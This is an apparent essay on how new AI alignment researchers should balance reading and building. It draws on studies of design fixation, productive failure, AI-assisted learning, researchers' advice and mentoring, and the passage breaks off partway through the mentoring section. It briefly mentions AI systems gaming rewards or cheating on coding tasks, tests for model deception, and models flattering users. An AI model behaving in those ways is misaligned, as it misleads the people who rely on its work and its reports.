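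Missing references may also matter. Kamal and Baten's main results separate papers by team size, decade and discipline, but not by the length of the reference list. If beginners' papers have shorter or less complete lists, some of the difference in disruption is an artefact of those lists. This is less of a problem for the finding about unusual journals, which they calculated only for papers that cited at least two journals.

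The database may also list experienced authors as beginners. Its software groups papers by author, and it can fail when someone changes her surname or publishes under different initials, so a professor's thirtieth paper may look like a first. Random mistakes of this kind would tend to hide a real difference between beginners and others. But a badly recorded paper may have both a garbled author name and a missing reference list, which would create both a false beginner and a high disruption score. The correlation alone can't show how common this is. Repeating the analysis on papers with complete reference lists, by authors whose careers have been verified by hand, would help check.

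Papers with a larger share of beginners among their authors were generally cited less after ten years. But among the most disruptive papers from teams made up mostly of beginners, the more disruptive ones tended to be cited more, so some of these papers were influential.

### Knowing another field, or knowing little of any

Outsiders and beginners seem to do well on different measures. The outsiders who entered subfields after a star's death wrote highly cited papers, but Azoulay and colleagues found that these papers did not radically disrupt the subfields. Beginners' papers score slightly higher on disruption and lower on citations. If a breakthrough has to change what other researchers do, the case is stronger for outsiders than for beginners.

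That case rests on people who knew another subject well. Delbrück could supply the statistics for Luria's experiment because he had spent years doing mathematics, and the contest winners could recognise a useful solution because they had worked with similar ones. A month of reading economics would teach the engineer some of the field's main ideas, but she wouldn't know the subject that well. She might not know which ideas economists had stopped believing, or how to adapt them when an assumption failed. This evidence is a better reason for alignment groups to recruit economists than for programmers to read economics.

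She already has some outside knowledge. Software engineers have long experience of finding rare failures in large systems, for instance by deliberately breaking one component and watching what happens to the rest. Applying such a method to a team of AI agents would be something like an expedition, and she could start at once. She would still need to find out whether alignment researchers had already tried it, which might take an hour if she asked one of them.

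The evidence on beginners doesn't show that it helps to know little. Kamal and Baten counted publications, not training, so a doctoral student who had read for four years before her first paper was as much a beginner as someone who had read for a week. Beginners might be more disruptive because they have no reputation to protect or because they choose different problems. The Refine programme recruited unorthodox thinkers to alignment partly in the hope that fresh minds would see what the field had missed, but a person can be both unorthodox and well read. Crick spent years learning other people's methods before he and Watson found the structure of DNA.

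## Does studying earlier work first help or hinder a learner's own ideas?

Publication records can't show whether reading less gives beginners unusual ideas. Psychologists have tested this more directly by showing earlier work to some people but not others, then asking everyone to come up with something new.

### Copying from examples

Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked 94 psychology students to invent creatures for an imaginary planet and toys for a toy company. They told the students to produce as many new and different designs as they could in 20 minutes for each task. Before each task, 50 of the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds, while the other 44 saw none. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. The example toys all had a ball and electronics, and involved a lot of exercise.

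Students who had seen the examples gave a tail to 37% of their creatures, compared with 15% in the other group, and antennae to 17%, compared with 5%. Averaged over the three features, the rates for creatures were 24% with examples and 11% without, and the rates for toys were 35% and 22%. The examples changed what students invented, but both groups produced about three designs per task.

A second experiment, with 91 students, added a 23-minute delay between some of the examples and the task. For creatures, the gap between the groups was 23 percentage points without the delay and 16 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

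In a third experiment, with 80 students, Smith and colleagues warned one group that examples restrict creativity and told them to make their creatures as different as possible. The example features appeared in 33% of this group's designs, compared with 25% for students who saw the examples without a warning and 16% for students who saw no examples. The warning clearly didn't help, but with 20 students in each group, the experiment doesn't show that it made things worse.

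Smith and colleagues think the cause is memory. In earlier experiments, Smith and Blankenship asked people to find a word that goes with "apple", "house" and "family". People who had recently studied the phrases "apple pie", "house-warming" and "family secret" were worse at finding the answer, "tree", apparently because those phrases came to mind first and blocked it. In the same way, a student trying to imagine a new animal may keep thinking of the three she has just seen.

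The research began with Jansson and Smith (1991), who called the effect *design fixation*. They gave engineering students and professional designers practical problems and showed half of them an example solution. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, people who saw the example reused its features more often in all four problems tested. The groups were small. One experiment compared 16 students who saw an example with 15 who did not, and another involved 13 professional engineers, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation*, an online outline of the paper.

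People in Jansson and Smith's study copied even the bad features of example designs. One problem, which the online collection cmudrc reproduces, was to design a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Smith and colleagues report that participants reused features from the examples even after being told not to. They also copied omissions, so when an example measuring cup for blind people had no way to deal with overflow, the designs of people who had seen it tended to lack one too.

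The finding about copied omissions is probably the most relevant one for a newcomer to research. If the engineer reads ten alignment papers and none of them includes an independent replication, she may design her own study without one and never notice the choice. Copying a bad method is less likely to harm her, because the experiment may visibly fail.

The evidence on fixation is less consistent than these experiments suggest. When Purcell and Gero repeated the original work, mechanical engineers fixated on the examples but industrial designers did not. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review that focuses on 25 experiments with similar designs, found that their methods and results varied greatly.

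### Narrower ideas can be more novel

People who borrow features from an example may still be original in other ways. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were also more novel.

One possible explanation is that people who spend longer on one kind of idea get past its obvious versions. Suppose the engineer has to list ten ways to stop an AI system gaming its reward. Without reading anything, she might list two ideas of each of five kinds, most of them obvious. After reading a paper on monitoring, she might list eight ways to monitor the system, and the last few could be new. Her list would cover fewer categories but contain more new ideas. This would fit Kaplan and Vakili's finding that new topics in nanotechnology tended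 to come from inventors who drew on a narrow range of earlier work.

*The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) suggests that some examples restrict people to familiar solutions while others prompt them to think of new ones. If so, a newcomer would do better to read a few unusual papers than several that all use the field's standard approach.

People may also be able to learn to resist fixation, although a one-line warning had no effect in Smith and colleagues' experiment. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation and its effects copied fewer features than the control teams (p = 0.025). This result is promising, but I think it needs repeating because there were so few teams.

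### A contest with open and closed notebooks

Copying is often sensible in research, because the earlier work may be better than anything a newcomer would think of alone. Boudreau and Lakhani's *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015) tested the benefits and drawbacks of copying in a two-week programming contest with 733 participants, about half of them professionals and the rest students. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automated system scored every program for speed and accuracy.

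Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill. In the closed group, people could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked privately for the first week, then shared everything.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
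| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th-percentile score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program with less work. Its active members reported an average of 10.0 hours over the two weeks, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. Of the 33 people in the open group who submitted a program, 30 looked at other people's programs, examining about 34 each. The benefits went mainly to those near the top, since the median score was slightly lower than in the closed group. Some people may have submitted early and stopped before the best programs appeared.

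Three experts measured variety by recording which of ten techniques each program used and counting each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group. This alone is weak evidence that reading made people think alike, because the open group also submitted less than a third as many programs and tried more approaches per program.

The way the programs clustered is better evidence. The chance that two randomly chosen programs used the same approach was about 15% in the open group and 10% in the closed group. Every program in the open group also used an approach with above-average potential, judged by the best score anyone in the contest achieved with it, so people had evidently seen what worked and followed it.

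The main weakness is that each condition had only one group. A single brilliant programmer who shared her work early could have raised all the top scores in the open group, because everyone could copy her. The prizes also differed. In the closed group, all the money went to the top scorers, while in the open group half went to people whose earlier work the top scorers credited. These rules could partly explain the lower effort in the open group.

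The third group is the most interesting for a newcomer deciding when to read. Its members tried almost as many approaches as the closed group, and their median score was about twice that of either other group. We would expect this if people benefit from working alone first and then studying others' work. But Boudreau and Lakhani included the group mainly as a check on the other two, and one group isn't enough to settle the question.

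The contest also had an immediate score that everyone accepted, which most alignment research lacks. When the open group converged on an approach, they had good reason to think it was the right one. Alignment researchers who converge on a method may know only that it is popular, so losing variety could do much more harm in alignment research.

### Trying a problem before learning the answer

The third group tried first and looked afterwards, which resembles a teaching method called *productive failure*. For example, a class might try to invent a measure of a basketball player's consistency before the teacher explains standard deviation. Most of the students' inventions will be wrong, but the lesson may make more sense to them.

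*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between students who tried problems before instruction and students who had the instruction first. It found a moderate advantage for trying first. The proposed explanation, as Times Higher Education describes it, is that the attempt brings to mind what students already know, and that when the teacher then compares their ideas with the correct solution, students can see which parts of the solution matter and why.

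According to Tech & Learning, second and fifth graders did not get the same benefit as older students from trying problems before instruction, and instruction first worked just as well for teaching procedures. Someone who only needs to calculate a standard deviation, for example, can learn the steps. Trying first seems to help more when students have to understand why the steps work or apply them to a new kind of problem.

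Results from ordinary courses can exaggerate the benefit of attempting problems before being taught how to solve them. At ETH Zurich, about 60% of the students in one course chose to attempt extra problems before key lectures. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports that their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the course's usual rate of 55 percent. But students who volunteer for extra work are probably more motivated than the rest, which likely explains some of the difference.

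Research on *worked examples*, which show a problem together with each step of its solution, seems to point the other way. In many experiments, beginners learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. John Sweller, the psychologist who developed cognitive load theory, attributes this to the limits of working memory. While searching for a solution, a beginner has to track the goal, the current step and several possible next steps, which leaves little capacity for learning the general method. Because a worked example supplies the solution, the beginner can use more of that capacity to learn the method.

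The advantage of studying worked examples shrinks as people learn more, and it can eventually reverse. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleagues call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Someone who already knows the method gains little from reading each step and has to spend effort matching the explanation to her own knowledge, so she learns more by solving problems.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. In productive failure, students always get the correct solution after their attempt, whereas the problem-solvers in worked-example experiments often get much less explanation. The two kinds of experiment also tend to measure different things. Worked examples are especially good for learning a procedure, and productive failure for understanding a concept.

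The engineer is an expert in some parts of her work and a beginner in others. She has written software for years, so she would learn little from a tutorial that explains every line of a data-loading script. But she may never have trained a *probe*, a small model used to test whether a larger one represents a particular piece of information. If so, she could start with a worked example and run it with small changes. The difficulty in testing whether a model is deceptive is mostly conceptual, so she might spend an hour designing her own test before reading a paper's method.

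### What programmers learn when AI helps them build

The argument for building quickly assumes that people learn from what they build, which may no longer be true if an AI assistant does most of the building. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

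All participants received short explanations of the library and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full, correct solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main ideas.

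The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower on average. They did not finish significantly faster, although all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. Some people in the AI group lost up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Fixing several of the errors required understanding how Trio works, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Productive failure works in a similar way, although here the programmers had to find the right answer themselves.

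From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
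| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did much better than those who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code. Asking only about concepts was almost as fast as having the assistant write everything. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that effort helps only if it goes into understanding.

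These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled. The highest score in the table also comes from only two people.

The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of what people would remember a month later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested students immediately and again later, comparing 29 who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI group did better on the programming tasks, averaging 0.89 out of 1 compared with 0.69, but the other group remembered more at both tests. At the later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line of code is a rather narrow measure of learning, but the result is in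 the same direction as Shen and Tamkin's.

Other experiments have often had similar results. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), AI help can improve people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided ability the same or worse, and the outcome depends heavily on how they use it. The paper does not conclude that AI is already harming learning on a large scale. Controlled experiments that measure learning include too few people to show this, and the larger records of everyday AI use don't measure what people learn.

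Shen and Tamkin's assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Today's AI agents can carry out a whole project with little input, and Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further. But a researcher may not need to learn everything she delegates. If the engineer never has to write Trio code again, forgetting it does her no harm. It would be more serious if a researcher let an agent design her experiments and analyse the results, because she then couldn't tell when it had made a mistake.

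Both of Shen and Tamkin's groups were building, so none of this is evidence for reading before building. But it does affect the choice, because in the simple model of a newcomer's first 24 months, the best amount of time to spend reading depended on how much she learned from a month of projects. The case for reading first is stronger if AI does the parts of a project that would have taught her something, and weaker if it explains each problem as she meets it.

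### From a 20-minute task to a six-month project

The students inventing creatures had 20 minutes, Shen and Tamkin's programmers had 35, and even the programming contest lasted only two weeks. Research differs from these tasks in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effects of earlier work.

Fixation might fade over a long project, because someone who spends months on a question gets criticism from colleagues and sees some of her ideas fail. The students drawing creatures experienced neither. But fixation might also grow stronger. Those students saw their examples once, for 90 seconds, while a researcher keeps returning to the same papers, talks to people who have read them, and submits her work to reviewers who expect it to look familiar. No experiment here shows which influence is stronger.

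The results on learning depend even more on the problem having a known answer. Productive failure works because a teacher eventually explains the solution. A paper or a mentor can do this while the engineer is learning an established technique, but nobody can tell her what she missed on an open problem, and six months of failure may teach her only that one approach didn't work. The experiments therefore apply much better to her first month, when she is learning the basics, than to the research that follows.

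These experiments also provide little evidence about reading in distant fields. The examples in the fixation experiments were solutions to the same problem, and everyone in the programming contest worked on the same task. A paper on employment contracts might be less likely to narrow a learner's ideas about AI systems, since she can't copy its solution directly, but the experiments did not test that.

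Some alignment researchers advise newcomers to write down their own ideas before they read, which is a way to combine building and reading over hours instead of months. The productive-failure studies and the contest's third group give this advice some support. If the engineer spent an hour on her own attempt before reading each of the ten papers most relevant to her project, it would take ten hours, or about 1% of her six-month grant. She would still read all ten papers, and she would have a record of any ideas that reading them first might have kept her from having.

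## What do alignment researchers tell newcomers to do, and does AI change the advice?

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022), a forum post, advises newcomers to write down their own ideas before reading. According to the post, many people find some kinds of ideas easier to come up with before they know the literature, because afterwards they can't easily ignore how others have framed the problem. The post also warns against spending years on mathematics. It recommends that newcomers learn linear algebra, calculus, probability and basic machine learning well, pick up the rest as they need it, and expect to get near the frontier in six months to a year.

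Other experienced researchers would tell a newcomer to start experiments within a month, to study dozens of subjects, or to spend a month talking and thinking even if it produces no results.

### Practise first what gives quick feedback

Neel Nanda's September 2025 plan starts with the month of basics (about 200 working hours, by his estimate) and a few weeks of short practice projects. The newcomer then takes on more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks very promising. The engineer would make that decision between 8 and 17 times in the last four months of her grant.

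Nanda argues that people learn a skill faster when they get feedback on it sooner. A newcomer may discover a mistake in her code within minutes, but a poor choice of research question may not become apparent for months, and even then she may not know whether the question was bad or she handled it badly. He therefore tells newcomers to start with the skills that give quick feedback and leave "research taste" for later. By this he means the judgement researchers use to choose questions, design experiments and notice which odd results matter. Until they have it, newcomers can take a question from a mentor or make a small extension to a published paper.

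He recommends reading papers alongside coding from the start. But he warns that many papers are misleading or false, including, he suspects, at least one he recently co-wrote.

He also warns about fads. Researchers crowd into a line of work for a year or so, discover its limits and move on. Their papers remain, so a newcomer who learns the field from its literature may start on a topic that the experts have just left. One of his examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into parts that may be easier to interpret. Nanda had worked on such tools himself, but by 2025 he thought researchers no longer learned much from small improvements to them.

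Fads are a problem for anyone who plans to spend three months on alignment papers, but building doesn't protect against them. A newcomer who takes a popular tool from a tutorial and starts improving it may join the same fad without reading any papers. An hour with someone who works in the area would probably help more than reading or building.

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo also advises starting early. He writes that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research in deep learning, and that coding skill matters more. He finds that people from physics and mathematics often expect to need much more theory than they do. In an earlier guide to interpretability, Nanda and Smith write that people "wildly overestimate" the skills required.

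Ngo is especially sceptical of junior researchers who want to do conceptual work, which means clarifying definitions, arguments and ways of framing a problem. He tells them to assume such work is useless until someone turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. His main exception is work on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. He says senior researchers may be able to think mostly at a high level because they have intuitions from years of experiments.

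Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, so his advice draws on more than his own career. But many of the beginners he has worked with came through MATS, a mentoring programme with competitive applications, and he could tell them when a research question was bad. Someone who follows the same timetable alone may do much worse.

### Study widely, because the field lacks the tools

John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who want to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands. Wentworth argues that such problems need ideas from other fields, because if the field's existing tools were enough, researchers would already understand them. He therefore advises newcomers to learn a little about many tools. He thinks this takes little study, because the first exposure to a subject teaches the most. Someone who has taken one course in control theory may forget the equations,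 but she will remember that the subject exists and what kinds of problem it is used for.

Wentworth's list has more than twenty subjects and books, including convex optimisation, information theory, game theory, economics, synthetic biology and statistical mechanics. If the engineer spent 100 hours on each of twenty, she would need 2,000 hours, or fifty forty-hour weeks. He doesn't expect anyone to cover everything and suggests skipping many prerequisites.

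He also wants students to use what they learn by keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. In his economics problem, *N* economists walk into a bar, each with some goods and a set of preferences, and the student has to calculate who ends up with what. Wentworth says he studied most of the subjects on his list because they were relevant to a problem that interested him, so his method is closer to building than the length of the list suggests.

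In a young field, it is often plausible that a problem remains unsolved because few people have worked on it, not because the field lacks an idea. The argument from missing tools overlooks this possibility. As evidence for studying broadly, Wentworth says that his main ideas about alignment came from many different subjects. This is good evidence that he found breadth useful, but it leaves out the students who studied as broadly and had no such ideas. One reader returned four years later to say that he had studied the same topics and enjoyed them, but didn't yet know whether they would help him improve the world.

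### A month without papers

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar held in 2026, object to early projects for a different reason. They think alignment researchers haven't yet stated the field's central problems properly, but funders and training programmes expect results within months. The organisers argue that the only predictable way to produce results that quickly is to accept an existing framing of the problem and work within it. Promising newcomers then end up working on questions they can answer, and few people look for better ones.

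This would be a serious drawback of building quickly. Suppose the engineer spends six months making a standard test for deception more accurate. If the test is based on a mistaken idea of deception, all her experiments could succeed without bringing anyone closer to detecting it.

Thirty people attended the seminar, most with substantial backgrounds in science or engineering. They had talks and one-to-one meetings with mentors, but learned mostly from one another, through an app where they could offer to explain a topic. At first they didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright to work on ambitious theory, and to avoid experiments and anything else on which they could make real progress in a month.

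When asked how strongly they would recommend the seminar, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity 8. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

These ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the seminar and made useful contacts, but poor evidence that it made anyone a better researcher. The participants had chosen to spend a month on theory, there was no comparison group, and a few weeks is too soon to know the long-term effect on their productivity. Some might also have felt that they understood much more when they had only adopted the views of the people around them. The organisers put little weight on the numbers and say they can't measure whether participants thought freely, which is what they most wanted.

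AFFINE didn't test broad reading either. Its organisers were pleased that participants filled whiteboards instead of reading or writing papers. If the seminar worked, it is evidence for conversation and unhurried thought, and the engineer might get neither from three months alone with a reading list.

### A dispute about learning or about problems?

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different kinds of research in mind. Wentworth observes that alignment researchers give newcomers wildly different advice, which tends to match their own path and work. He says his own guide is suited to theoretical research like his. Ngo lists Wentworth's main research programme among the directions that newcomers overrate. If Ngo is right, few people need the preparation that programme requires.

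The engineer could study AI systems that game their rewards as an experimenter or as a theorist. As an experimenter, she might train two versions of a model and count how often each one cheats on a coding task, which could show her within a day that her guess was wrong. As a theorist, she might ask what cheating means when a system exactly follows a careless instruction from its developers. She can't answer that by counting, and although she can look for counterexamples and argue with colleagues, she may never be sure whether she has made progress. Nanda's rule of practising first what gives quick feedback therefore works well for the experiment but helps little with the definition.

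For conceptual work, *7 traps* suggests an exercise with faster feedback than usual. A small group proposes a solution to the whole alignment problem, tries to break it, patches it and tries again. Their solutions will probably be bad, but they learn which obstacles keep coming back.

Ngo also sees value in theory. He writes that asking the right question can matter more than getting a concrete result, and that inventing game theory largely meant asking what the best strategy in a two-player game would be. He thinks very few people succeed at such work and that it takes exceptional mathematical ability. He recommends quick experiments to most newcomers, but in 2026 he also helped teach theory to a few as an AFFINE mentor.

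Nanda and AFFINE's organisers still disagree about what newcomers learn from projects that someone else suggested. Nanda expects people to develop good judgement about questions by working through many projects, including suggested ones. AFFINE's organisers fear that suggested projects teach newcomers to see only the questions that the field already asks. *7 traps* similarly warns against joining a senior researcher's programme without understanding how it would help to solve alignment as a whole.

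Neither side has tested this, but organisers could do so by assigning applicants at random to a month of small experiments or a month of open discussion. A year later, each participant would propose five research questions, and experimenters and theorists would rate them without knowing who had written them. If experimenters and theorists preferred the questions from the same group, that would be evidence about how people learn to choose problems. If experimenters preferred the experiment group's questions and theorists preferred the discussion group's, the dispute would mostly be about which problems matter.

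Time is another source of disagreement. In the comments on *7 traps*, one reader objected that important ideas in new fields had come from people with years of wide, deep education. Another reply was that if transformative AI might arrive in two or three years, a newcomer couldn't spend two of them preparing. Both could be right, since a method that produces the best researchers after ten years may produce nothing useful in two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully drive their own improvement less than a year away. Anyone who finds that likely has a strong reason to skip long courses of study.

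### AI has made building cheaper

Most of this advice dates from before AI agents could carry out long software tasks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

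Much of the work in an alignment experiment, such as writing the training code or finding out why a run crashed, is well specified, meaning that someone can check the answer. Deciding whether the experiment measures deception at all is a different kind of task, and METR's figures provide little evidence about it. A newcomer also has far less computing power than Anthropic, so she may not see the same gain.

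Software companies offer more detailed evidence of what happens when one part of a job becomes easier. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied successive generations of AI coding tools. Their data covered 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026, according to *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The table combines figures from that article with those in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Each row includes the effect of the tools in the rows above.

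| Tools in use | Increase in coding activity | Increase in software releases |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic completion of code | 40% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 140% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone until they finish | 180% | 30% |

Developers wrote far more code, but people still had to review it, fit it into existing products and decide when to release it. More new apps also reached the app stores, yet downloads didn't rise to match. Either the additional apps were worse or users had trouble finding them.

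Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of obstacle by comparing 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Evidence on code quality is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that AI-written code can create extra work later and leave developers understanding it less well. However, a controlled experiment found no sign that code written with AI help was harder for other developers to maintain.

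### Why judgement could become scarcer

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is only 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that more code is a poor substitute for human work. A simple version of the standard formula shows what follows. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *J* the amount of human judgement, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

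output = (½C⁻³ + ½J⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises coding by 180%, *C* becomes 2.8 and output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26%. Judgement also becomes more valuable. A 10% improvement in *J* would have raised output by 4.5% before AI, but raises it by 9.5% when *C* is 2.8. The equal weights are an assumption, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them.

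If research works the same way, a newcomer now gains less from coding faster and more from choosing good problems and recognising bad results. AFFINE's organisers reach a similar conclusion because they expect AI to keep improving fastest at problems with clear answers, which would make progress depend on people who can work out what to ask.

The analogy with software is imperfect, though. Reviewing a code change is a narrower task than deciding whether a result about deception is convincing, and none of these studies measured how well people choose research questions. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model human judgement as indispensable for some scientific tasks, especially where data are sparse, but they assume this rather than show it. AI may also become good at judging. Demirer and colleagues expect better tools to relieve some of the present bottlenecks, and if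 they do, the advantage of human judgement could last only a few years.

Nobody has shown that reading is the best way to acquire judgement, so newcomers shouldn't necessarily read more even if judgement becomes the scarce skill. AFFINE's organisers point out that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that you couldn't do yourself. A researcher who has never trained a probe will struggle to see why an agent's probe is misleading. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who let AI write their code learned less about that code. The engineer may therefore need to build a few things by hand for practice, even when an agent could build them faster.

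### More papers on fewer topics

AI could also affect which questions people choose. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, of which a language model trained for the task identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

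To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area samples of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data. Scientists who followed up on AI papers also engaged with one another 22% less.

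The difference is small (under 5%), and it is between two groups of papers from the same period. Science as a whole would become narrower only if AI papers replaced more varied work, but they may have added to it instead. Papers that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which might make their subjects look more alike than they are. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning used to analyse data, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics. Their results are therefore only a loose guide to what happens when an alignment researcher hands an experiment to an agent.

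However, their explanation for the narrowing does seem relevant. AI is easiest to apply where there is plenty of data, and in alignment that means questions with a ready-made benchmark and an automatic score. Since 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count already relied on automated metrics, researchers using AI may produce many more papers of the same kind. A newcomer who wants to add something different could pick a question that an agent can't score, but she would lose the quick feedback that Nanda recommends.

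### The engineer's timetable with agents

Suppose a typical project takes the engineer one week to choose, four to build and one to check. In 24 weeks she finishes four projects. If an agent cuts building to one week, each project takes three weeks and she finishes eight. Choosing and checking now take up two-thirds of her time instead of one-third.

If she chooses a bad question, she loses three weeks instead of six, so she has reason to read less before trying one. But she also has to choose twice as often, and each time she needs to know what others have done. Together, these changes favour reading a little before each project over doing a long survey at the start.

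Reading also takes less effort with AI. Nanda suggests giving a model the paper and asking it questions, then explaining the method to it and asking for corrections. Because models tend to flatter their users, he advises telling the model that somebody else wrote the explanation.

AI may save the most time in searches of distant fields. On the earlier, generous assumption that unusual references cause papers to become hits, a three-day search of economics was worth the engineer's time if it had at least roughly a 4% chance of turning up a useful idea. If an agent reduces her part to half a day, a chance of about 1% is enough. That half-day has to include checking whether the idea fits her problem, which may still require asking an economist.

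## Which training and mentoring practices produce useful researchers?

A good mentor can tell a newcomer which papers to read and which experiments to skip. That advice may help her more than any way of dividing her time between reading and building. Studies of mentoring seldom record how much trainees read, but they show which kinds of help are associated with later success.

### What mentors pass on

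Leading scientists attract talented students, who might have done well whoever taught them. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to separate the effect of teaching from that of students' talent, using the records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who matched on 11 characteristics, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Of the winner's students, Ma and colleagues counted only those who had graduated before the prize, when their mentor looked no better than the others in the group.

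These students were 5.2 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjusting for the students' own citations, their co-authors and other characteristics, Ma and colleagues still found that the odds were 2.1 times as high for winning a prize and 1.4 times as high for entering the Academy.

Ma and colleagues think the mentors who later won prizes passed on *tacit knowledge*, meaning skills that are hard to write down, such as choosing a problem or framing a question. If so, a newcomer can't get the same benefit from reading. But they inferred this knowledge from the students' success and did not measure it. The students may also have helped their mentors win, since a mentor with a brilliant student may win a prize for work they did together.

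The students' early careers are evidence against a simple difference in talent between the two groups. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and the future prizewinners' students initially received fewer citations than the other students (28 a year, compared with 37). They overtook the others about ten years after graduating, so an evaluation after two or three years would have wrongly favoured the other mentors.

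Students also did better if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with that mentor. The smaller share is partly a result of success, because someone who leaves research after her doctorate may have written every paper with her mentor, while someone with a thirty-year career has probably written most of hers without one. Both measures also cover whole careers, so they are no reason for the engineer to abandon a mentor's topic in her first year.

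### Learning from two mentors

A trainee with two mentors can combine the mentors' knowledge. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another as a postdoc, a researcher in a temporary post after the doctorate. The study compared the wording of abstracts that the trainee and the two mentors had published separately before the training ended. Trainees counted as successful if they later trained at least one student or postdoc of their own, and 60% never did.

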